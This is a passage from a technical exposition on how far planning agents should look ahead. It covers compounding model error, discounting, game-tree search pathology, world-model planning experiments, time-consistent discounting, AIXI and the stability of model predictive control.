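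When states are continuous, almost every prediction is slightly wrong, so the size of the error matters more. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one tick, and let L be the most by which one tick can multiply the gap between two nearby states. The next prediction starts from the previous one, so each tick multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε. After H ticks the error is at most

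ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1, and Hε when it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth and calls the result the compounding-error problem.

| L | Largest error after 15 ticks | After 100 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 15ε | 100ε |
| 1.1 | 32ε | about 138,000ε |

If L is below 1, as it is for a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, old errors fade and a long simulation stays close to the truth. The error bound soon grows too large to be useful when L is above 1.

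In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially on average. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth, so it reaches a tolerance Δ after about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

With λ = 1 per second, an initial error of 1 millimetre grows to the tolerance of 1 metre in 6.9 seconds. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely adds only 2.3 seconds, and doubling the time to 13.8 seconds requires measuring it to a thousandth of a millimetre. This limit applies even if the model's equations are perfect, because the agent never knows the starting state exactly. But it is a limit on predicting individual paths, and an agent can sometimes choose well without predicting the path. For example, it may be impossible to predict how a ball will bounce down a bumpy slope, yet certain that it will end up at the bottom.

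### Why less data calls for a shorter horizon

An agent that learns its model from experience has a further reason to look less far ahead. Jiang and colleagues separate the discount factor that defines the agent's goal, γ_eval, from the one it uses for planning, γ. The agent tries each action n times in each state, estimates the probabilities of the next states, and follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, its loss compared with the best policy is no more than

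R_max (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/p)/(2n))

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from relying on the estimates, and it grows with γ because errors in the model affect more ticks and more policies become candidates. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal (if there are no ties), the one that takes the largest immediate reward. When γ is close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, which is 256 out of 1,024 for ten states and two actions. With so many candidates and so little data, a poor policy can look best by luck, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

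If the logarithm stays roughly constant, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) that minimises the bound is proportional to √n, so doubling the horizon takes about four times the data. But the bound is too loose to use for choosing an actual horizon. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, 25 observations of each action in each state and 95 per cent confidence, it is lowest at γ = 0.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, with 1,000 data sets of each size. The researchers solved each estimated model exactly for eleven values of γ and measured how well each resulting policy did in the true environment with γ_eval = 0.99.

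In a typical environment, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. An agent whose goal gave weight to rewards a hundred ticks away therefore did best with an average horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of less than three ticks.

A short horizon does unusually little harm in these environments, because each action scatters the agent over half of the states and so has little influence on where it will be several ticks later. In the corridor that leads to a pit, by contrast, a single step determines the outcome. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a larger reward lies beyond the horizon, as on the line with two prizes, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Scarce data is a reason to consider a shorter horizon, but how much the agent can safely shorten it depends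 on how long its choices matter.

A designer can estimate the best γ without knowing the true environment. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and scored the policy in a model learned from the third. They rotated the parts and chose the γ with the highest average score. This method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that the scores can be biased when the held-out part is small, because a short-sighted policy may do well in a model with too little randomness.

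### Deeper search in game trees

Searching deeper can lead a program to choose worse moves even if it predicts every move correctly. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the program's decisions more and more random. The cause is error in the static evaluation at the end of each line of play.

A small artificial game shows how this happens. White and Black take turns, and each always has two moves. Every position with White to move is either won or lost for White. In a won position, White has one good move, after which either reply by Black leaves White in a won position. White's other move is bad because one of Black's replies leads to a lost position, though the other leads to a won one. In a lost position, both of White's moves are bad. Suppose the evaluation is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and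 the program combines the results by minimax. If both moves look equally good, it tosses a coin.

| Half-moves searched from a won position | Chance of choosing the good move |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |

At eight half-moves the program evaluates 256 positions and gets about 26 of them wrong. Minimax rejects a move if even one of Black's replies appears to win, rather than averaging the scores, so a single error can be enough to make the program reject a good move.

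Several changes remove the problem. One is an evaluation that becomes more accurate as the game proceeds, though in the example it would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time after four half-moves just to match the two-half-move search. Another is similarity between neighbouring positions. If all four positions two half-moves ahead are won, the search is wrong about the present one only 3.6 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for evaluating it directly. If all four are lost, the error rate is 2 per cent. Deeper search therefore helps in games where most positions stay clearly good or clearly bad for several moves.

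The pathology may also come partly from reducing every position to a win or a loss. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that a model with real-valued scores and a suitable description of their errors doesn't show the pathology. It adds that game programs generally play better when they search deeper, so the early mathematical models were missing something about real games. Thirty years after the pathology was discovered, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) still listed as an open question which combination of factors matters most.

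### Experiments with learned world models

In current robotics research, the model is often a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of each action in an internal code. *HaM-World* (2026) tests the effect of the horizon directly by training one world model for each of four simulated control tasks and then changing only the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner samples sequences of actions, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new sequences near them, and repeats. Each sequence's score includes a learned estimate of the value of the state it ends in.

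| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return found | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Making a two-legged "cheetah" run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Looking 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as looking six ahead, and the results were worse on three tasks. Compounding prediction error plausibly contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. The model's prediction error after 20 steps was larger for the arm than for the finger (14.05 against 11.55), yet the arm lost 16 per cent of its return and the finger lost 86 per cent. The planner also had to search a much larger set of action sequences with the same number of samples, and the experiment doesn't separate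 the effect of wrong predictions from the effect of sparser sampling.

A second study found the opposite trend. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested 16 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, with 20 episodes each. Their main model builds on V-JEPA 2.1, a network already trained on large amounts of video. The planner received a picture of the finished task and scored each path by how close any of its predicted states came to that picture.

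| Planner's horizon | Action sequences per round | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 30% |
| 30 steps | 17 | 47% |
| 30 steps | 100 | 52% |

The first two rows use about the same amount of computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The tasks take an expert between 16 and 53 steps, and five steps were too few to reach most of the goals. To check whether prediction errors caused the failures at the short horizon, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. With the horizon kept at five steps, success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40 per cent at twenty steps.

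The weak point was scoring the end of each path by its closeness to the goal. That score is a poor terminal value when the robot has to make a detour, such as moving its gripper around an object before grasping it. A longer horizon let the planner evaluate states beyond the detour, and this helped more than the loss of accuracy hurt.

The two studies are compatible because the best horizon depends on how the agent evaluates the end of the path. The planner in *HaM-World* had a learned estimate of later rewards and could stop early, whereas the Meta-World planner had only a distance. Training also matters. *VIGOR* (2026) trained separate agents with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps on a finger-spinning task and a door-opening task. Those with longer horizons learned more slowly but eventually reached similar returns. In *UniJEPA* (2026), planning success rose from 68.4 per cent with two steps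 to 75.8 per cent with five, while ten steps gave only a marginal gain at half the speed.

Failure on distant goals may have a cause other than compounding error. *JointGV* (2026) tests a published model, DINO-WM, on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The model succeeds almost every time when the goal is 25 steps away, in 5 of 50 attempts at 50 steps, and never at 125. The planner's settings are the same at all three distances, so the Meta-World explanation could apply here too.

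*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) offers stronger evidence that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better planning. The task is to steer a dot through a door between two rooms, using a world model called LeWorldModel. Singh's best model reached 94 per cent of goals 25 frames away but only 26 per cent of those 100 frames away. Of three trained versions, the one with the worst one-step predictions did best on the distant goals, reaching up to 80 per cent. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) follows up this result and concludes that the predictor was not the problem. Singh used one training run per version and 50 episodes per test, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

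### Weighing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the model to predict several steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, as it must when planning. Training on more steps helps only up to a point. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), success on distant goals rose from 32 per cent with one-step training to 69 per cent with five-step training, then fell to 37 per cent with ten. Alrasheed and colleagues found that five-step training increased the distance at which their model could reliably recognise good actions from five steps to ten, but that training on up to twenty steps brought no further gain while the planner's horizon stayed at five.

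A model can also predict each future moment directly from the present one, so that no prediction depends on another. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) raised average success from 85.8 to 90.5 per cent this way. Lengthening the original model's time step gave 71 per cent, so the gain depends on how the model learns to predict over the longer interval.

Some planners combine a fine model with a coarse one that skips over time. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared the two on recordings of a robot arm. The fine model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds, because it needed only one prediction to reach that point. But like a single slice, the coarse model can miss what happens in between.

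More accurate long-range predictions help only a planner that looks that far ahead. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) added a training objective that improved these predictions, yet planning success rose by only about 5 per cent in relative terms. The largest gains in accuracy came beyond 200 steps, but the planner looked only 50 to 100 steps ahead.

An agent can stop each path where the model becomes unreliable, rather than using one fixed length for every path. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how much error accumulates around each state and uses that estimate to set the horizon. Another common method trains several models on the same data and ends a path when their predictions differ too much. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models, on the grounds that the usual handful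 estimates uncertainty poorly on long paths.

This is the most sensible remedy for a model that is accurate in some places and inaccurate in others, but it has two weaknesses. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, such as the missing wall, so their predictions can match and still be wrong. The agent also needs a fair way to compare paths of different lengths. If rewards are never negative, a path that stops early has a lower total reward, so the agent will avoid unfamiliar places unless it adds a terminal value.

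The last remedy is to simulate only a short way and rely on a learned terminal value for the rest. A simple sum shows the trade-off. Suppose γ is 0.99, the terminal value is wrong by 10, and each simulated tick adds 0.05 to the error in a path's score. The total error after H ticks can then be as large as

10 × 0.99^H + 0.05H

The total error is lowest at about 70 ticks, where it is roughly 8.5. If the terminal value is wrong by only 4, the total error rises from the first tick, so any simulation makes the score less accurate. An agent with a more accurate terminal value therefore gains less from looking ahead with a flawed model.

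Experiments support parts of this. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that planning over a longer horizon made up for errors in a learned terminal value. But *TD-M(PC)²* warns that overestimated values can persist through training, so the agent keeps choosing paths that end in overrated states.

MBPO (2019) made short simulations popular. It trains a policy on simulations that start from states the agent has visited, so they never get far from real experience. *World Models* (2026) explains that MBPO's theory limits the gap between predicted and real returns to an amount that grows in proportion to the simulation's length and the one-step error. However, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer simulations produced better policies over the range it tested, possibly because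 more of them reached a success the policy could learn from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that none of these remedies eliminates compounding error, and that errors need to stay small enough for the agent's decisions to remain sound.

### Limits of computing and limits of knowledge

An agent may have to stop searching early because it lacks the computing power to continue, or because its model isn't good enough to make further search worthwhile. The two limits need different solutions. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) cuts the average time for a ten-step plan from 1,235 to 375 milliseconds. That helps an agent that is short of time, but the agent whose model is missing a wall would still make the same mistake.

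Searching deeper can make choices worse even with a perfect model, if the search samples too few paths. Jiang and colleagues showed this with UCT on RockSample, a standard test problem, using a perfect simulator. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated paths per decision, an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of paths. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) likewise notes that a longer horizon needs more samples. When a test lengthens the horizon without adding samples, as in *HaM-World*, a decline caused by the search can therefore be mistaken for model error.

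Changing one thing at a time can show whether the search or the learned model makes a longer horizon worse. In an eight-task experiment by Alrasheed and colleagues, success at opening a drawer fell from 100 to 75 per cent when the planner looked 20 steps ahead instead of five, using a quarter of the full number of action sequences. With the full number, success returned to 100 per cent, so searching too few sequences had caused the loss. If performance at the long horizon instead recovers when the true simulator replaces the learned model, the model's errors caused the loss.

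Energy storage has the same two limits. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an *effective* planning horizon, beyond which more information about the future adds no profit, and distinguishes it from the *optimal* horizon when forecasts are uncertain. Faster computers can help an operator plan as far as the effective horizon, but they don't improve the forecasts. In the chaotic example, a computer a thousand times as fast still couldn't predict the system accurately beyond 6.9 seconds.

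## Deciding again at every step: the moving horizon

An agent that plans over τ usually carries out only the first action of its plan. It then builds a new cone from the state it has reached and plans again over the same length of time. The end of the cone moves forward with the agent, so engineers call this a *moving horizon* or receding horizon.

If the model is right and the system is deterministic, the agent has already simulated everything in the new cone except the last tick. Suppose the piece on the number line starts at 0 with τ = 3 and steps right. The four paths that began with a step left drop out. The other four lose their first tick and become two-tick paths from position 1, and each can continue in two ways. The new cone X(1, 3) therefore has eight paths again, and its final slice is {−2, 0, 2, 4}.

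### What the agent gains by planning again

Planning again lets the agent respond to surprises. Suppose the reward is 6 at position 3, 5 at −3 and 1 everywhere else. The best three-tick plan from 0 is to step right three times. On the first tick, a gust of wind carries the piece left to −1 instead. An agent that sticks to its list of moves ends at 1 and collects 3 in total. An agent that plans again from −1 steps left twice to reach the reward of 5 and collects 7 in total.

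In principle, the agent could prepare for the gust by choosing a *policy*, which gives an action for every possible history. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the agent will encounter only one. Planning again at each step lets it choose actions for that history alone. It can also recover from gusts that its model left out, which no policy derived from that model would cover.

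The added tick can also bring a prize or a dead end into range. But the agent that moved back and forth around the small prize with τ = 4 never got close enough to the large one for this to happen.

### A prize that grows while the agent waits

The added tick can also do harm. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, on any day it chooses, and the prize pays 1 − 1/(k + 1) on day k, which is 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, and so on towards 1. The table compares three agents. The first considers today and the next four days. The second knows that day 10 is its last. The third considers the whole future, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day.

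| Today | Five-day window plans to take it on | Fixed last day plans to take it on | Discounting by 0.9 plans to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| Day 2 | Day 6 | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 10 | Day 3, and takes it |
| Day 10 | Day 14 | Day 10, and takes it | |

The agent with the five-day window always plans to take the prize on the last day it can see. Each day, another day comes into view, so the agent postpones again and never collects anything. Each plan is the best one for its window, and nothing unexpected happens, so the agent revises its plan only because the window has moved. A longer window makes no difference, but an agent that looks only at today takes the prize at once and gets 1/2.

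The discounting agent scores days 2, 3 and 4 at 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583 on the first day. A day later all three scores are larger by the same factor, 1/0.9, so day 3 is still the best. In general, waiting from day k to day k + 1 increases the score only when k(k + 2) is less than γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999 the agent waits until day 31 and gets about 0.97. The closer γ is to 1, the more the agent eventually collects, but at γ = 1 it waits forever and gets nothing.

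### Which agents keep to their plans

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call an agent *time-inconsistent* if it changes its mind even though it took the planned action and then observed what it had planned for. They note that a sliding horizon of fixed size is time-inconsistent, while a fixed finite lifetime is time-consistent. With a fixed lifetime, the cone still loses the branches the agent didn't take but gains no tick at the far end, so it shrinks as the agent ages.

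The proof is in earlier work. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, who use the growing prize with a two-step window, let an agent on day k give any weight d(k, t) to a reward on day t. They prove that the agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

One direction holds because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. For the other, suppose the agent must choose between a reward on day t₁ and another on day t₂, sized so that the weights of day 1 make them equally good. If the ratio of the two weights is different on day k, a small change to one reward makes the agent prefer one of them on day 1 and the other on day k. The five-day window fails this test because it gives days 5 and 6 the weights 1 and 0 on day 1, but gives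 both a weight of 1 on day 2.

Many rules use weights that depend only on the delay, t − k, so every weight moves one date later each day. The shifted list is a multiple of the original only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter credit this special case to Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955. If a rule instead attaches its weights to dates, any fixed list of weights is consistent.

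| Rule | Weight on day t, seen from day k | Consistent? | When it takes the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day window | 1 if t < k + 5, otherwise 0 | No | Never |
| Day 10 is the last | 1 if t ≤ 10, otherwise 0 | Yes | Day 10 |
| Geometric | 0.9^(t − k) | Yes | Day 3 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + 0.2(t − k)) | No | Day 2 |
| By date | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Yes | Day 1 |

Economists often use hyperbolic discounting to describe people. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The hyperbolic rule in the table produces this reversal, and no geometric rule can. The hyperbolic rule is therefore inconsistent, which means only that an agent using it would break its plan in some environment. With the growing prize, the agent plans on day 1 to take the prize on day 2, and does so. Consistency doesn't make a plan good, since the agent with weights by date never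 changes its mind and collects only 1/2.

A planner that discounts geometrically but stops simulating after H ticks is also technically inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss by adding up the differences between the lists of weights the agent uses on different days. For this planner, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is less than 2γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, that is about 0.1, out of a maximum total reward of 10. The growing prize needs far less look-ahead, and with γ = 0.9 an agent with only a two-day window takes it on day 3. Without discounting, the bound for a five-day window is uninformative, because it is 10, twice the most reward the window can hold.

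An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for it. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights, and look for a plan that no player wants to break. For the five-day window, one such plan is to take the prize on day 5, or failing that on day 10, day 15 and so on. When day 5 arrives, the next chance is outside the window, so the agent takes its 5/6. But the same plan starting on day 4 is just as stable, and so are three others, so the players have to agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use consistent weights.

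A simpler remedy is to carry out all five days of a plan before making another. This also yields 5/6, but the agent can't respond to surprises during those days. An agent could keep most of the yield and most of its ability to respond by changing its plan only when an observation contradicts it, or when the new plan is better within the period that the old one covered.

### The horizon of an ideal agent

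More computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. But it still has to add up rewards to some final cycle. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* calls the choice of that cycle the model's only significant arbitrary choice, and the later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reviews the options without settling on one with confidence.

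A fixed lifetime gives consistent plans, but the designer often doesn't know it in advance, since how long people run a system depends on how well it works. Geometric discounting just replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary number, the discount factor γ. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) measures an agent's reach by the delay beyond which half of the total weight lies. With γ = 0.95, this is about 14 cycles, whatever the task. Hutter notes that a reach of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

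Letting the horizon go to infinity is worse. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would give it a reward of only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before it rests, and this working period goes to infinity with its lifetime. An immortal agent therefore works forever and gets no reward, like the undiscounted agent with the growing prize.

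Weighting rewards by date avoids a fixed time scale. If cycle t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent at cycle k has a reach of k more cycles. It therefore looks further ahead as it gets older, and it never breaks a plan. Hutter finds this attractive and suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours a more extreme version, the *universal discount*, which weights cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. Its reach grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. But both kinds of agent start out short-sighted, and an early mistake may be irreversible.

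An infinite horizon also raises the question of whether any program could approximate such an agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that AIXI is not *limit computable*, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. This is partly because a program may never discover whether two actions are exactly tied. If the agent may choose any action within a small margin ε of the best, a limit-computable version with an infinite horizon exists, although nobody can tell when its guesses have settled.

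### Model predictive control

Engineers use the moving horizon to steer machines and chemical plants, and call the method *model predictive control*. The controller usually minimises a quantity such as the distance from a target state plus the effort of getting there. A controller is *stable* if it brings the system to the target and keeps it close. A controller can plan perfectly over each window and still be unstable.

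Suppose a machine's distance x from its target doubles on every tick unless the controller pushes back with a force u:

x(t + 1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Each tick adds a penalty of x² + 3u², which penalises pushing heavily. The controller plans the pushes that minimise the total penalty over the next N ticks, applies the first push and plans again. The table gives the results when x starts at 1.

| Horizon | Distance after 1 tick | After 10 ticks |
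|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 2 | 1,024 |
| 2 ticks | 1.5 | 58 |
| 3 ticks | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 4 ticks | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.0004 |

With a horizon of two ticks, the controller pushes too weakly because it counts all the effort of the push but misses most of the benefit, which comes after the horizon. It does this on every tick, so the machine goes out of control.

To see when this cannot happen, let V_N(x) be the lowest possible cost of N ticks from x. After each tick, the controller's next plan drops the completed tick and adds one at the far end. V_N must fall if the old plan can be extended by a tick that costs less than the one just completed. If V_N keeps falling by a sufficient share of each tick's cost, the system approaches its target. In the example, V₂ rises from 4 to 9 on the first tick, while V₃ falls from about 7.9 to 5.8. A longer plan usually ends nearer the target,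 where another tick adds little cost.

Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, turn this into a minimum horizon. Their controllers don't have to end each plan in a safe set or add a terminal value. In the simplest case, the controller can always reach the target in one tick, at no more than γ times the lowest possible cost of a tick in its present state. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) Stability is then guaranteed if

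N ≥ 2 + ln(γ − 1)/(ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

For γ = 5, the right-hand side is about 8.2, so the controller needs nine ticks. For large γ, the minimum grows roughly as γ ln γ.

This guarantee covers the worst case among all systems with the same γ. In the doubling example, a push of −2x reaches the target in one tick at a cost of 13x², so γ is 13 and the formula gives 34 ticks, although three are enough. For a controller that plans again on every tick, Grüne and colleagues cite a proof that the underlying test is tight, meaning that whenever its result is negative, some system with the same property is unstable.

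Stability does not guarantee a low total cost. The same analysis shows that with γ = 5 and a horizon of nine ticks, the total cost could be about five times the lowest possible. With a horizon of 20 ticks, it is at most 6 per cent above the lowest possible.

A controller needs a long horizon when the cost has to rise before it can fall. Grüne and colleagues also study systems in which the controller can hold the cost after n ticks to at most Cσⁿ times its lowest present value, where σ is below 1 and C allows for an initial increase. If C is 1, the cost can fall from the start, and even a two-tick horizon guarantees stability. If C is larger, a faster decline doesn't always compensate for the larger C. Extending the horizon from two ticks to four makes the region of C and σ values with guaranteed stability 129.4 per cent larger.

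One way to shorten the horizon is to multiply the cost of the last tick by a weight ω, so that the state at the end of the plan counts for more. This changes γ − 1 to γ − ω in the numerator. For γ = 5, a weight of 3 reduces the minimum horizon from nine ticks to six. The weight acts as a terminal value. In the doubling example, a weight of 4 makes the two-tick controller push exactly as hard as the three-tick one, because two further ticks would cost 4x².

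The other adjustment is to plan less often. Grüne and colleagues were interested in controllers that send commands over unreliable networks. Such a controller sends a sequence of actions, which the machine carries out until the next message arrives. For γ = 5 and a horizon of seven ticks, their formula gives no guarantee if the controller plans on every tick, but gives one if it carries out three actions before planning again. The guarantee assumes that the model is right, so it excludes losses from responding to surprises three ticks late.

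Applying such results to a real machine requires a value for γ or a similar quantity, which is hard to find for a complicated system. *Predictive Control Algorithms* (2014) presents a method for checking the assumptions behind a similar guarantee.

### One cone or many in Fractal Monte Carlo

Only the step-by-step version of Fractal Monte Carlo has a moving horizon; the other version, "swarm wave", grows a single cone. The step-by-step version discards its walkers after each action, which wastes much of their work. After a scan of 15 ticks, the walkers whose first action was the chosen one have already simulated 14 ticks from the agent's next state. The program can't easily reuse this work, because each walker stores only its current state and its first action, and the next decision needs its second action. Recording every action would solve this, but memory use would grow with the horizon.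 With 30 walkers and a horizon of 15 ticks, 1,000 decisions take 450,000 simulated ticks, while a single cone of 1,000 ticks with the same number of walkers takes 30,000.

The step-by-step version may also switch actions because it draws fresh samples each time. When two actions are equally good, chance determines which one gets more walkers, so the agent may turn left on one tick and right on the next although nothing has changed. With the growing prize, the program would probably make the opposite mistake from the five-day planner and take its 1/2 at once. Walkers that take the prize on the first day have a reward before the others do, so the others tend to copy them.

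The single cone has no moving far end, so this kind of postponement can't happen. If the programmer sets a target score of 0.9, the first path that can reach it takes the prize on day 9. Replaying that path leaves no way to respond to surprises, but Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester also propose using the single cone to produce thousands of good games to train a neural network. The cone wouldn't need to respond to surprises then, because the network would choose the actions during play.
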